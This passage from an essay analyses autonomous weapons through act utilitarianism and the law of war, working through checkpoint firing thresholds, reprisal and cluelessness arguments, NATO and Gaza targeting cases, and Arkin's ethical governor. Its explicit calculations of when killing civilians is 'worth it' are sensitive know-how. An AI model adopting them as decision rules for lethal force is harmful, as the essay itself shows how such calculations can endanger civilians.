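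Bombing also made a hamlet less secure, which lowered its next rating in the system and made more bombing likely. A checkpoint weapon could create the same feedback loop if it estimated $p$, the probability that a car holds a bomber, partly from recent attacks nearby. Shooting a family might provoke more attacks, which might raise the estimate for the next car from 0.75 to 0.80, and the weapon would then fire on a car it would previously have tried to disable. The new estimate could be accurate, but if the first calculation had left out reprisals, it would have omitted a danger that the shooting helped to create.

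Evidence from other wars is mixed. A 2010 study by Condra and colleagues, summarised by Dell and Querubin, found that civilian casualties caused by counterinsurgent forces in Afghanistan were associated with more insurgent violence over the following six weeks to six months. It did not find this in Iraq. In Chechnya, Lyall found in 2009 that insurgent attacks fell substantially in villages that Russian forces had shelled, compared with villages they had not shelled. He argued that the shelling was close to random, partly because the soldiers firing the guns were often drunk. The results might conflict because the insurgents differed in how much they depended on local people or how easily they could retaliate. An engineer who based a robot's predictions on one of these wars could choose the wrong one.

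### The threshold under different forecasts

To include these effects at the checkpoint, let $f$ be the expected number of further deaths if the weapon kills a family, and $b$ the expected number if a bomber succeeds. Killing a family then costs $4+f$ lives instead of 4, and a successful bombing costs $6+b$ instead of 6. The threshold is

$$p^* = \frac{4+f}{(4+f) + 0.2\,(6+b)}.$$

If a successful bombing leads to 20 further deaths, perhaps because it encourages more bombings, the threshold falls from 0.77 to 0.43. If killing a family leads to 20 further deaths, the threshold rises to 0.95. The table shows some combinations.

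| Further deaths after killing a family | None after a bombing | 5 after a bombing | 20 after a bombing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.82 |

Later effects don't have to be very large to change the weapon's choice. At $p = 0.7$, it disables the car if later deaths aren't counted, but three further deaths after a successful bombing would be enough to make it fire. At $p = 0.9$, it fires if later deaths aren't counted, but seven further deaths after it kills a family would make it disable the car.

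Dell and Querubin measured guerrilla squads and attacks, not deaths, and studied repeated bombing, not one shooting, so their results do not give a value for $f$. As a rough illustration, suppose that killing a family raised the chance of an attack in each of the next twelve months by 9 percentage points, and that each attack killed six people. Then $f$ would be $0.09 \times 12 \times 6 \approx 6.5$, and the threshold would be about 0.90.

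If the Chechen result applied, $f$ might be negative. If shooting a family frightened people in the area enough to prevent three deaths elsewhere, the threshold would fall to 0.45. If it prevented four, the threshold would be zero, and the weapon would fire on any car with even a slight chance of holding a bomber. Under act utilitarianism, deaths prevented through terror count like any others, although the terror also counts as suffering.

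The calculation uses only expected deaths, so $f$ is 20 whether a shooting always leads to 20 reprisal killings or has a one-in-a-hundred chance of starting a massacre that kills 2,000. If the chance of the massacre were one in a thousand, $f$ would fall to 2 and the threshold would fall from 0.95 to 0.83. An army would need records of thousands of similar shootings to tell those two probabilities apart.

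### The cluelessness argument

Even good records of reprisals would cover only a few years. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that the consequences we cannot foresee undermine consequentialism altogether. Applied to killing, his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Whether an act is right depends on all its consequences compared with those of the alternatives, however distant they are.
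2. Killing or sparing someone affects who meets whom and which children are born, and these changes spread through later generations.
3. The foreseeable consequences are therefore only a tiny part of the total.
4. We have no idea which act the rest of the consequences favour.
5. So we are almost entirely clueless about which act is right.
6. A moral theory that leaves us this clueless cannot guide what we do, so we should reject it.

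In Lenman's best-known example, a bandit in ancient Germany spares a pregnant woman who turns out to be a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. The bandit could not have found out anything that would have warned him.

Some effects of a strike fade over time, but its effects on who is born do not. If the weapon kills two children at the checkpoint, their descendants will never exist, and those descendants would have affected others in turn. These lasting effects count against the objection that the third step fails because most effects fade.

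The first step is easier to reject, because many utilitarians judge an act by its foreseeable consequences rather than its actual ones. *Cluelessness* (Greaves, 2016) uses this distinction to argue that even if we may never know which act will turn out better, we can know which is better given our evidence, provided the unknown effects cancel out in expectation.

Greaves relies on the *principle of indifference* to show that they can. This principle gives equal probability to possibilities when the evidence does not favour one over another. Her example is helping an old lady across a road. Helping her might somehow lead to a murderous dictator in the next century, but so might leaving her on the kerb, and we have no reason to think either is more likely to do so.

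Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that sparing the family at the checkpoint leads to a distant war that kills a million people. That adds one expected death to sparing them. If killing them has the same chance of leading to such a war, that also adds one expected death to killing them, and the comparison stays the same. One of the acts may really lead to war, but the weapon has only this calculation to decide by.

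The reply works only if the evidence is balanced in this way. If killing the family made the distant war twice as likely as sparing them did, $f$ would rise by 1 and the threshold would go from 0.77 to 0.81. That doubling is a difference of one in a million, which is far too small for anyone to measure.

Greaves accepts that cases of *complex cluelessness* are harder. In these cases, there are real reasons to expect large effects in each direction but no clear way to weigh them. Reprisals are an example. Killing a family may bring recruits to the insurgents and cut off tips, but it may also frighten drivers into stopping. These are separate mechanisms with separate evidence, so there is no basis for assuming that they are equally strong. If an engineer can say only that $f$ lies between −3 and 20, the threshold lies between 0.45 and 0.95, and the calculation does not settle what to do at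 $p = 0.7$.

*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes. The checkpoint case gives some reason to take this seriously, because even there the distant effects of killing and sparing are not perfectly balanced. Killing young children tends to leave fewer people in later generations, and hedonistic act utilitarianism has to count the pleasure and pain those people would have felt. Whether that makes the shot worse depends on how good their lives would have been, which nobody at the checkpoint can estimate.

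Greaves points out that the problem is just as bad for other plausible moral theories, because they also give some weight to consequences. But a theory with firm rules against certain acts can still give an answer when forecasts are useless. Under pure consequentialist control, the weapon needs values for $f$ and $b$. An engineer who leaves them out in effect sets both to zero, which gives the threshold of 0.77 and assumes that nobody will retaliate.

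## Is the legal test of proportionality a utilitarian calculation?

The rule of proportionality already requires commanders to compare the civilian harm they expect from an attack with the military advantage they expect. This resembles a small utilitarian calculation, but a weapon programmed to maximise welfare would sometimes fail the legal test, and it would also refuse attacks that the law allows.

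### Questions that come before the weighing

The checkpoint car raises no question of proportionality, because that rule protects bystanders and the people in the car are the target. If they turn out to be a family, the weapon has attacked civilians by mistake, and a lawyer would ask whether there was good enough reason to take them for attackers and whether anyone could have checked further. A large military advantage can't make up for weak evidence or for failing to make a check that was possible.

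No treaty specifies how probable it must be that a target is lawful. When the United Kingdom ratified Additional Protocol I in 1998, it declared that the duty to treat a doubtful person as a civilian applies only in cases of "substantial doubt" and doesn't override a commander's duty to protect his troops. Under the British reading, danger to the soldiers counts, as it does in the firing threshold. Even so, a 30% chance that the car holds a family looks like substantial doubt. If it couldn't disable the car, the utilitarian weapon would fire to kill whenever the probability of a bomber was above 0.40, so it would sometimes shoot at cars more likely to hold a family than a bomber.

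To raise the question of proportionality, we have to change the case. Suppose it is certain that the car holds a bomber, but shots to kill him would also hit civilians in a bus shelter behind the car. Shots to disable the car would miss them, and the car would be well past the shelter before the bomb went off. Disabling still fails one time in five, so an average of 1.2 soldiers would die if the weapon chose it. The utilitarian weapon therefore fires to kill if there is one civilian in the shelter, and fires to disable the car if there are two.

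The legal duty to take precautions comes first, and it favours disabling the car if feasible. Whether it is feasible depends on how much risk soldiers must accept to protect civilians, which lawyers dispute. If they must accept this risk, the law forbids killing even one civilian in the shelter, although the utilitarian weapon would do so. If they need not, the remaining question is whether the civilian deaths are excessive in relation to stopping a bomb that would kill six soldiers. Two deaths probably aren't excessive, so the law would permit a shot that the utilitarian weapon would not take.

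### What each test counts

Enemy combatants' deaths don't count as harm under the legal test. Suppose an air strike on a barracks would kill forty sleeping conscripts and one civilian cook, and would save ten soldiers on the attacking side. If every death counts equally, the strike kills 31 more people than it saves, and an act utilitarian would need some further benefit to justify it. A military lawyer would weigh the cook's death against the advantage of destroying a company of enemy troops, and would probably approve. Earlier, counting the bomber's own life raised the firing threshold to 0.91 if soldiers could capture him, but proportionality gives no reason for that increase.

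The legal test also covers fewer kinds of civilian harm. It includes death, injury and damage to civilian property, but not grief or lost income, and lawyers disagree about whether mental injury counts. The day of fear that deprived 10,000 townspeople of a combined 27 years or so of pleasure would not normally count, although Article 51 separately bans attacks whose main purpose is to spread terror.

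The military advantage has to be "concrete and direct", which excludes remote or speculative gains. Australia declared when it joined the protocol that military advantage includes the security of the attacking forces, so under its interpretation the six soldiers' lives count. It is less clear whether deaths from reprisals count. If a strike drives recruits to the insurgents, who then kill twenty villagers, an act utilitarian counts those deaths like any others, but a lawyer may well say that the insurgents caused them, not the attack.

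The philosopher Thomas Hurka defends a moral version of these limits in *Proportionality in the Morality of War* (2005). He argues that only some goods can help justify the killing in a war. Stopping the aggression that provoked the war counts, and so can further aims such as disarming the aggressor or deterring others. Lifting the economy out of a recession does not count. Hurka doesn't restrict harms in the same way, so a recession caused by the war would count against it.

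Hedonistic act utilitarianism counts all pleasure, whatever its source. Suppose a strike kills three civilians who each had fifty years left to live, and ten million people at home enjoy watching the footage. If each viewer gains as much pleasure as ten minutes of ordinary life contains, together they gain the equivalent of about 190 years, while the dead lose 150. The viewers' pleasure belongs in the sum even if, as a utilitarian would point out, broadcasting such footage also has bad effects and viewers could enjoy something else. Hurka's account excludes that pleasure, however many people are watching.

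Hurka also argues that a military advantage, such as destroying a tank, matters only because of the aim it serves. Soldiers fighting for an unjust cause therefore have nothing relevant to weigh against the civilians they kill, so they can't meet his test even when they attack the same sort of target with the same care as their opponents. The law applies one test to both sides. This is practical, since nearly every government believes its own cause is just, but it means that a legally acceptable strike may serve no good purpose.

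### Excessive harm and the best outcome

Even if both tests counted the same things, they would ask for different comparisons. Suppose we could put civilian harm $H$ and military advantage $M$ on one scale. An act utilitarian would calculate $M - H$ for the attack and for every alternative, and choose the highest. The legal test looks more like a ban on attacks for which

$$H > kM,$$

where $k$ expresses how much harm a given advantage can justify before the harm becomes excessive.

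If $k$ were 2, a commander could lawfully kill fifteen civilians for an advantage worth ten lives, a net loss of five lives. If $k$ were 1, he could no longer lawfully do more harm than good, but he could still choose the second-best attack, subject to the duty to take precautions. He could also choose not to attack, because the law never obliges anyone to do so, whereas act utilitarianism requires an attack whenever attacking has the highest score.

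The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, treats a disproportionate attack as a war crime only if the attacker knows the harm would be "clearly excessive" in relation to the overall advantage. A prosecutor would therefore have to show a larger imbalance than a military lawyer would need to advise against a strike. Neither has a value for $k$, and many lawyers would object to the equation because it assumes a common scale for harm and military advantage that doesn't exist.

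### Is there a common unit?

One of the best-known statements of this objection is in a 2000 report to the prosecutor of the ICTY, the United Nations tribunal for crimes in the former Yugoslavia. A committee had examined whether the prosecutor should investigate NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia. It wrote that proportionality is easy to state but hard to apply, because the comparison is often "between unlike quantities and values", such as innocent lives and the capture of a particular objective.

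The committee listed four questions that remain open once a commander accepts the principle:

1. What relative values should he give to military advantage and to civilian harm?
2. What should he include in the totals?
3. Over what period and area should he measure them?
4. How far must he expose his own forces to danger to protect civilians?

An engineer has to answer all four questions before a weapon can do the calculation. An act utilitarian would, at least in principle, value everything by its effect on welfare, include everyone, set no limit in time or space, and give soldiers' and civilians' lives equal weight. The law leaves more to judgment. The committee expected the answers to vary with the background of the person deciding, and thought a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander were unlikely to assign the same values.

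We can agree about clear cases without a common unit for measuring military advantage and civilian harm. In the committee's examples, nobody may bomb a refugee camp whose only military significance is that people there are knitting socks for soldiers, but a farmer ploughing a nearby field shouldn't rule out an attack on an ammunition dump.

Suppose that capturing a bridge would kill eight civilians, and an honest commander can't decide whether that is excessive. Reducing the deaths to seven probably wouldn't settle the matter, as it would if the bridge were worth exactly eight lives on a scale he understood. Philosophers use cases like this to argue that some pairs of values are *incommensurable*, meaning that no common scale measures both.

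A utilitarian can explain the hesitation differently. Military advantage has no value of its own, so the commander should ask how many lives capturing the bridge would save, and he hesitates because he doesn't know. If capturing it would end the war up to ten days sooner, and forty people are dying each day, it might save anywhere from zero to 400 lives. That uncertainty is much larger than the difference between seven deaths and eight. This seems to me a fair reply to the claim that comparison is impossible, but the machine would still have to make the kind of forecast that varied so much between wars.

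### Commanders compare them anyway

Another reply is that commanders have to decide even without a common unit for weighing civilian harm against military advantage, and often do so sensibly. The committee proposed that a "reasonable military commander" should determine the relative values. It accepted that people would argue over close cases, but thought that reasonable commanders would often agree when civilian harm was clearly disproportionate.

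That may be enough for a court, which can concentrate on flagrant cases, but a machine needs an answer in close cases too. In *Unreliable Protection* (2020), Statman and colleagues asked experts to judge hypothetical strikes and found wide disagreement about how much civilian harm was acceptable. An engineer could still estimate an average exchange rate from commanders' decisions, much as Mazeika and colleagues inferred values from language models' choices. If most commanders would accept two civilian deaths to destroy a rocket launcher but refuse at six, the rate is between two and six. But this rate would only describe what commanders do, and it would rise if they all became more willing to kill civilians.

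The NATO cases also show how much the proportionality test depends on what counts as one attack. On 12 April 1999 an aircraft fired a guided bomb at a railway bridge at Grdelica, in Serbia, and hit a passenger train crossing it. The crew then aimed a second bomb at the far end of the bridge, but the train had slid forward and the bomb hit it again. At least ten people died. Nobody could weigh those deaths before the first bomb, because the train appeared less than a second before impact, but the crew knew a train was there before they fired the second.

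NATO's commander explained that the pilot believed he still had to accomplish his mission. According to Amnesty International's *NATO Intervention in Yugoslavia, "Collateral Damage" or Unlawful Killings?*, this suggests that the pilot understood his task as destroying the bridge however many civilians died, which would violate both distinction and proportionality. The committee's members disagreed about whether the second bomb was reckless, but recommended no investigation. A weapon that treated destroying the bridge as a fixed goal would have repeated the crew's choice, but one that recalculated before each shot would at least have weighed the bridge against the lives of the people on the train again.

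Eleven days later NATO bombed the state television station in Belgrade. ICTY's *Final Report to the Prosecutor* puts the dead at between 10 and 17. NATO apparently realised that the strike would interrupt broadcasting only briefly, a small benefit compared with so many deaths. But the committee judged the strike as part of a wider attack on Yugoslavia's command network, including its transmitters, and didn't find the casualties clearly disproportionate. An act utilitarian would weigh the deaths at the station against what this strike added, which was very little if bombing the rest of the network achieved nearly the same result.

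There was also a dispute about whether a television station was a lawful target at all. Fenrick (2001) noted in *Targeting and Proportionality during the NATO Bombing Campaign against Yugoslavia* that NATO appeared to classify more kinds of object as military objectives than was traditional. The committee held that a station is a military objective if it forms part of the military communications network, but not if it merely builds support for the war.

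Adding up deaths across a campaign raises a similar problem. In January 2000, judges at the tribunal suggested that repeated attacks in a legal grey area might together be unlawful, even if no single one clearly was. The committee replied that a series of lawful attacks doesn't become a crime merely because there are many of them. It estimated that NATO killed about 500 civilians in 10,484 strike sorties, or one for every 21 sorties. For an act utilitarian, a hundred strikes that kill five people each are as bad as one that kills 500, if nothing else differs. But each strike still needs its own justification, and a campaign with a good total can contain many bad strikes.

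### Casualty estimates and approval levels

Although the law doesn't specify how much civilian harm a given military advantage can justify, armed forces use numbers to prepare the decision. *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009), an instruction from the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, sets out the US military's procedure. In outline, planners confirm the target and check whether civilians or protected buildings are within range of the weapon's effects. If so, they look for a different weapon or way of attacking that would reduce the danger. They estimate casualties only if a danger remains, using the type of building and its usual occupancy at that time of day.

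The result estimates likely harm but doesn't quantify military advantage or determine whether the harm is excessive. It also leaves out people whose presence planners can't predict, such as pedestrians and drivers passing through, who make up most of the civilians at risk at a checkpoint.

Estimates of civilian deaths can also determine who has to approve a strike. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American air commanders needed the defense secretary's approval for any strike that they expected to kill more than thirty civilians. Michael Gordon reported in *The New York Times* that July that commanders had proposed more than fifty such strikes and had received approval for all of them. Whether a strike was lawful also depended on how much the target mattered, so one expected to kill forty people could be lawful and one expected to kill five could be unlawful.

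An engineer who programmed that number into a weapon as a limit would change its meaning. The weapon would treat 29 expected deaths the same as none. It could carry out ten strikes with an expected total of 290 deaths without consulting anyone, but would stop to ask about a single strike expected to kill 31. Human staff have a similar incentive to estimate just below the limit, but someone senior may notice repeated estimates of 29.

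### Published claims about Gaza

*'Lavender'* (2024), by the journalist Yuval Abraham for *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*, reports the claims of six Israeli intelligence officers about Israel's use of automated analysis together with casualty limits in Gaza. They said a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war, and that a check of several hundred cases had found it wrong about 10% of the time. Some said they had spent around twenty seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that it was a man. According to two of them, the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant in the first weeks, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander.

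The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described the system in question as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources, and said analysts must examine each target independently. It also said it assesses proportionality for each strike and doesn't attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive.

*The New York Times* reported in December 2024 that an order on 7 October 2023 had let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. In earlier conflicts with Hamas, it reported, officers had often approved strikes only if they expected no civilian harm, and the limit had rarely reached ten. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed after the Hamas attack that day, but said its forces had consistently followed the law. The two investigations relied heavily on anonymous officers, and a limit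 doesn't show how many civilians a typical strike killed. But they agree closely on the figure of 20, and the military's denial is more about what Lavender does than about what the limits were.

If the claims are accurate, a utilitarian would have found the limits hard to defend. A strike that kills 15 civilians and one suspected junior militant takes 16 lives. If there is a 10% chance that the suspect is not a militant, killing a real one would have to prevent about 18 deaths on average for the strike to save as many lives as it takes. Few junior fighters are likely to be that dangerous. The legal test doesn't count the militant's own life, but it still requires a military advantage large enough to justify 15 civilian deaths, and a limit fixed by rank can't reflect what this particular man was doing.

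Under the usual definition, Lavender would not be an autonomous weapon, because officers approved the strikes. But twenty seconds is very little time to judge proportionality, so their approval alone doesn't show that anyone did.

### The rules in December 2026

Existing humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, but no treaty on these weapons settles when a human must make judgments about proportionality. The UN human rights office has questioned whether machines can make the complex assessments the law requires, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

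The Geneva talks have produced the most detailed proposals. Under GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the December draft, states would ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control". A human would assess the legal obligations, and commanders would limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. Without human intervention, the system could not significantly change its own mission parameters, for instance by learning during the operation. A checkpoint weapon that revised its firing threshold after each attack might break that rule.

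The group changed the text before adopting its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Its chair told a preparatory meeting that the report still requires control and human judgement and includes measures for exercising it. Austria complained at the same meeting that last-minute changes from a few delegations had removed important paragraphs, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia accepted the need for human control but wanted each state to decide what form it takes. According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey had said at the group's final session that the wording creates no new legal standard and doesn't require constant direct control.

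At the review conference in November, the United States proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines, according to WUWM's *Killer robots* (2026). CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reports that Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed negotiating a rulebook. Under the convention's consensus rule, any of its 128 parties can block a decision. The compromise gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument. The group can also recommend whether the instrument should be binding, so a treaty remains possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). For now, the conference has added no binding requirement of human judgement.

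General Assembly resolutions show wider support, but they don't bind states as a treaty would. In October 2026, 163 states in the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, voted for a resolution calling for negotiations. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) lists the five opponents as the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. That vote did not itself set a standard for human judgement. The Assembly was more specific about nuclear weapons in 2025, when it voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand human control and oversight of their command systems, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

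Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, updated in January 2023, sets US policy on autonomy in weapons. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment, except for some systems, such as supervised defences against incoming missiles. The directive doesn't require a person to approve each attack, so a commander could make the judgment when he switches the weapon on, if he understands what it will do and where.

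That is difficult if, as the ICRC warns in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), users probably won't know who or what the weapon will strike, or when and where. A commander might expect no civilians near a tank at noon, but the weapon could find the tank an hour later beside a queue for bread. A person or a machine would then have to replace the commander's outdated judgment with a new one.

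The ICRC wants human judgement and control backed by firm limits on use. Its working paper proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that can be triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. Under that ban, an army could not deploy the checkpoint weapon against the people in the car, whatever the value of $p$. The army could not have the weapon target the car instead, because the ICRC would also limit targets to objects that are military by nature.

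## How does the calculation work inside fixed limits?

Under constrained optimisation, a machine discards the forbidden acts before it compares the rest. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, used US Army funding to develop a program that does something close to this, called the *ethical governor*. *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) describes a prototype that controlled the weapons of a simulated drone. The researchers made up the weapon data and damage limits, so the results show how the design works but not how often a real weapon would choose correctly.

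The robot's control software proposes an attack, and the governor allows it, changes the weapon or the aim, or blocks it. The governor doesn't search for targets itself. Arkin named it after the device James Watt used to keep steam engines running at a safe speed.

### The order of the tests

Before the governor considers an attack, someone must have authorised lethal force, the attack must serve a military need, and a person must have accepted responsibility for it. The program then applies four tests in order:

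1. *Identification.* The robot's perception software labels a possible target as, say, a combatant and attaches a degree of certainty. The certainty must reach a threshold that people set before the mission.
2. *Prohibitions.* The attack must not break any active rule from the law of war or the rules of engagement. A single breach stops it.
3. *Obligation.* At least one rule of engagement must require the attack, such as "Enemy convoys must be engaged".
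4. *Proportionality.* The program must find a weapon and a release position whose expected harm is acceptable for that target.

If the certainty is too low, the robot can move to get a better view. If a prohibition applies because the target is wounded or has surrendered, the program reclassifies the person as a noncombatant and alerts friendly forces to take a prisoner. The third test is stricter than the law, because the governor fires only if a rule requires it, while a commander may attack any lawful target.

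Unlike the firing threshold at our checkpoint, the certainty threshold does not change with the number of people at risk. Suppose the rules there oblige the weapon to shoot bombers, and a commander sets the required certainty at 0.95. At $p = 0.9$ the governor blocks lethal fire, although shooting would cause fewer deaths on average. If the commander sets the required certainty at 0.6 instead, a car at $p = 0.7$ passes the first test, and the program then treats it as an enemy target. The published outline has no step that carries the remaining doubt into the estimate of harm, so the estimate omits the 30% chance of killing a family of four, which is 1.2 expected deaths.

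### How the program chooses a weapon

For the fourth test, the program needs data on each weapon. These are the made-up figures for an attack on a convoy of two to four vehicles:

| Weapon | Effectiveness | Radius for enemy casualties | Radius for civilian casualties | Radius for structural damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 0.5 ft | 1 ft | 0.5 ft |
| Hellfire missile | 20% | 10 ft | 20 ft | 10 ft |
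| GBU-12 bomb | 90% | 1,000 ft | 2,000 ft | 500 ft |

The program uses these circles and data about the surroundings to estimate the "carnage", which covers structural damage and casualties among civilians, enemy soldiers and friendly forces. Arkin and colleagues describe this as working "in a utilitarian manner", but they give no weights for adding the parts together, and the weights affect which position the program selects. If every casualty counted equally, it would select a position where two civilians and four enemy soldiers would die over one where seven soldiers and no civilians would die.

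The program starts with the most effective weapon. It tries every release position that would neutralise the target, discards any that would break a prohibition, and keeps the one that causes the least carnage. It then checks whether that carnage is acceptable given the target's military necessity, a score from 1 to 5 for its importance. If it is, the search ends. Otherwise the program moves on to a less effective weapon, and if no weapon passes, it blocks the attack.

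People wrote the limits in advance:

| Military necessity | Most collateral damage allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 | Medium |
| 4 | Medium |
| 5 | High |

"High" is the top casualty category, so an attack on a level 5 target cannot fail this test however many people it kills, and only the prohibitions still protect anyone. The legal rule of proportionality has no such exemption for very important targets. The report also doesn't specify how many casualties count as low, medium or high, and an engineer would have to decide that before anyone could judge whether the limits were strict.

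### The funeral and the convoy

The drone in the tests had orders to attack enemy soldiers and vehicles inside two "kill zones". For the demonstration, its control software proposed an attack on every enemy it identified.

In one scenario, the drone finds enemy soldiers gathered at a funeral in a cemetery. They are inside a kill zone, and the drone has identified them with enough certainty. But the program counts the cemetery as a cultural landmark and prohibits attacks on identified targets close to one. The governor blocks the attack, reports the reason and lets the drone continue its mission. It never estimates the harm the attack would cause, so the number of soldiers doesn't affect the result.

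The written version of this prohibition bans attacks on cultural property, but the version in code is broader because it bans attacks on targets near that property, and somebody has to set the distance. The protection also depends on the map, since the attack would have gone on to the later tests if nobody had marked the cemetery as a landmark.

In the other scenario, the drone finds an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded block of flats to the north and a parked taxi to the south. No prohibition rules out attacking the convoy itself, and a rule of engagement requires it, so the program looks for a place to drop the GBU-12. It rejects positions that would damage the hospital, which a prohibition forbids, or the flats, which would be more harm than the target's importance allows. The program finds a position that spares both buildings and approves the attack, although the people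 in the taxi may die.

The two buildings are protected differently. If the convoy were a level 5 target, the hospital would still be safe, but the limit that protects the flats would no longer apply. The convoy's level is uncertain because Arkin and colleagues describe its importance as relatively low in one passage, with a score of 2, and as moderate in another. A score of 3 would have allowed medium damage.

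A Hellfire missile might have spared the taxi, since its radius for civilian casualties is 20 feet, compared with 2,000 feet for the bomb. The program didn't evaluate the missile because the bomb had already passed the program's checks.

### How much of this is utilitarian?

The program compares total harm only when it chooses a release position for a particular weapon. It doesn't compare the best position for the bomb with the best position for the missile, or compare either with leaving the convoy alone.

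An act utilitarian would compare using the bomb, using the missile and holding fire. Suppose the taxi holds two civilians and the convoy holds ten soldiers, who would all die if it were destroyed. The bomb is certain to kill the civilians and has a 90% chance of destroying the convoy, while the missile spares the taxi but has only a 20% chance of destroying the convoy. If every death counts equally, the bomb is best only if destroying the convoy would save at least 13 lives elsewhere. If it would save 11 or 12, the missile is best, and if it would save fewer than ten, the drone should hold its fire. The governor would approve the bomb in every case, unless someone changed the target's score or the rule that requires the attack. The drone carried four missiles. If each had an independent 20% chance, firing all four would destroy the convoy 59% of the time, but the outline considers only one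 weapon at a time.

The program therefore satisfices rather than maximises, and the target's score determines what is good enough. In the earlier case, a bomber is certainly in the car and civilians are standing in a bus shelter behind it. Shooting him is the most effective option, so the program checks it first. At level 5 it would shoot even if that killed ten people in the shelter, although disabling the car would kill an average of only 1.2 soldiers. At level 1 it wouldn't shoot if there were a single person in the shelter, although one death is fewer than 1.2. Depending on the score someone has given the target, the program can kill many more bystanders than a utilitarian would, or hold fire when a utilitarian would shoot.

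Telling the program to minimise carnage across all weapons wouldn't fix this. It would tend to choose the chain gun, which hardly endangers anyone but has only a 2% chance of stopping the convoy. To choose well, it would need a value for the good of destroying the convoy, on the same scale as the harm. The table of limits avoids that calculation. The people who wrote it decided how much harm each level of importance could justify, and whoever scores the target decides which limit applies. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, a later account of the governor by Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, describes the proportionality calculation as the utilitarian part and the legal prohibitions as the rights-based part. That fairly describes where the ideas came from, but the machine itself makes very little of the moral trade-off.

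### Hard limits and penalties

The governor's prohibitions are hard limits, because no military gain can outweigh them. An engineer could instead allow the machine to break a rule at a price. It would then choose the act with the highest value of

$$U(a) - kV(a),$$

where $U(a)$ is the expected good that the act does, $V(a)$ measures how badly it violates the rules, and $k$ is the penalty for each unit of violation. Suppose shooting a surrendering sniper counts as one violation and $k$ is worth 50 lives. The machine will spare him if shooting him would save 40 lives, and shoot him if it would save 60. A hard limit protects him in both cases.

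At the checkpoint, a penalty for shooting a family has the same effect on the firing threshold as further deaths from reprisals. With six soldiers at risk, a penalty worth 20 lives raises the threshold from 0.77 to 0.95, which looks much like a rule against firing below 95% certainty. But if a successful bomber would kill 60 soldiers, the threshold with the penalty falls to 0.67, while the rule still requires 95%. At $p = 0.9$, the rule would then forbid shooting. An act utilitarian would object that this wastes more than ten lives on average, since disabling the car leads to 10.8 expected deaths besides the bomber's and shooting leads to 0.4.

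That objection depends on the estimates being right. Suppose a machine faces a thousand occasions on which breaking a rule would gain nothing, and its forecasts of the gain are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 20 lives. If it breaks the rule whenever the forecast gain exceeds a penalty of 50 lives, it will do so about six times, each time because of a bad forecast. If it had ten independent ways to break the rule on each occasion, it would do so on about sixty of them. A machine that picks the highest-scoring act tends to pick acts whose benefits it has overestimated, and a hard limit prevents those errors from causing violations.

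A very large penalty can have the same effect as a hard limit. If no act could be better than another by more than 1,000 lives, and every breach counted as at least one violation, any $k$ above 1,000 would stop the machine from breaking a rule whenever it had a lawful option. The two designs differ when every option breaks a rule. A machine with penalties then picks the option with the best total after penalties, while one with hard limits has no permitted option. The governor avoids this problem because it can always choose not to fire.

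A hard limit doesn't remove uncertainty. A rule against shooting civilians depends on the machine's estimate of who is a civilian. If the machine must be at least 95% certain that someone is a legitimate target before it fires, and its estimates are accurate, five in every hundred people who only just reach that threshold would be the wrong targets, and the program would record no violation.

### Overrides and the "guilt" score

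The limits also restrict the robot more than they restrict its operators. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) presents a prototype "responsibility advisor" and discusses the consequences of letting operators override the robot. Arkin told Communications of the ACM that one override, like a big red button, stops the robot from shooting, and another lets people order an attack that the robot has refused. Before such an attack, the program explains its refusal and two people must approve the order. Military lawyers also receive a message so they can review the attack afterwards.

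Letting two officers override the robot is useful if it has refused to fire at a tank because an old map shows a hospital that no longer exists. But two tired officers may agree to an unlawful attack. Their approval doesn't make the attack lawful, and the review comes too late for the people they kill.

Arkin and colleagues later added an "ethical adaptor", which restricts the robot's weapons after an attack goes wrong. It keeps a running score that they call guilt. After each attack, the robot compares the damage it observes with the damage it predicted. If the damage is worse than predicted, the score rises by

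$$a_j(\beta_j - \theta_i),$$

where $\beta_j$ measures how bad the incident was, $\theta_i$ is a threshold for that robot, and $a_j$ is a number from 0 to 1 that depends on the mission. The incident measure combines friendly casualties, civilian casualties, and any civilian casualties or damage above what the target's importance allowed. As the score rises, the robot loses its most destructive weapons first. Once the score passes a maximum, it loses all of them until people have reviewed the mission, though an operator who accepts responsibility may be able to override this as well.

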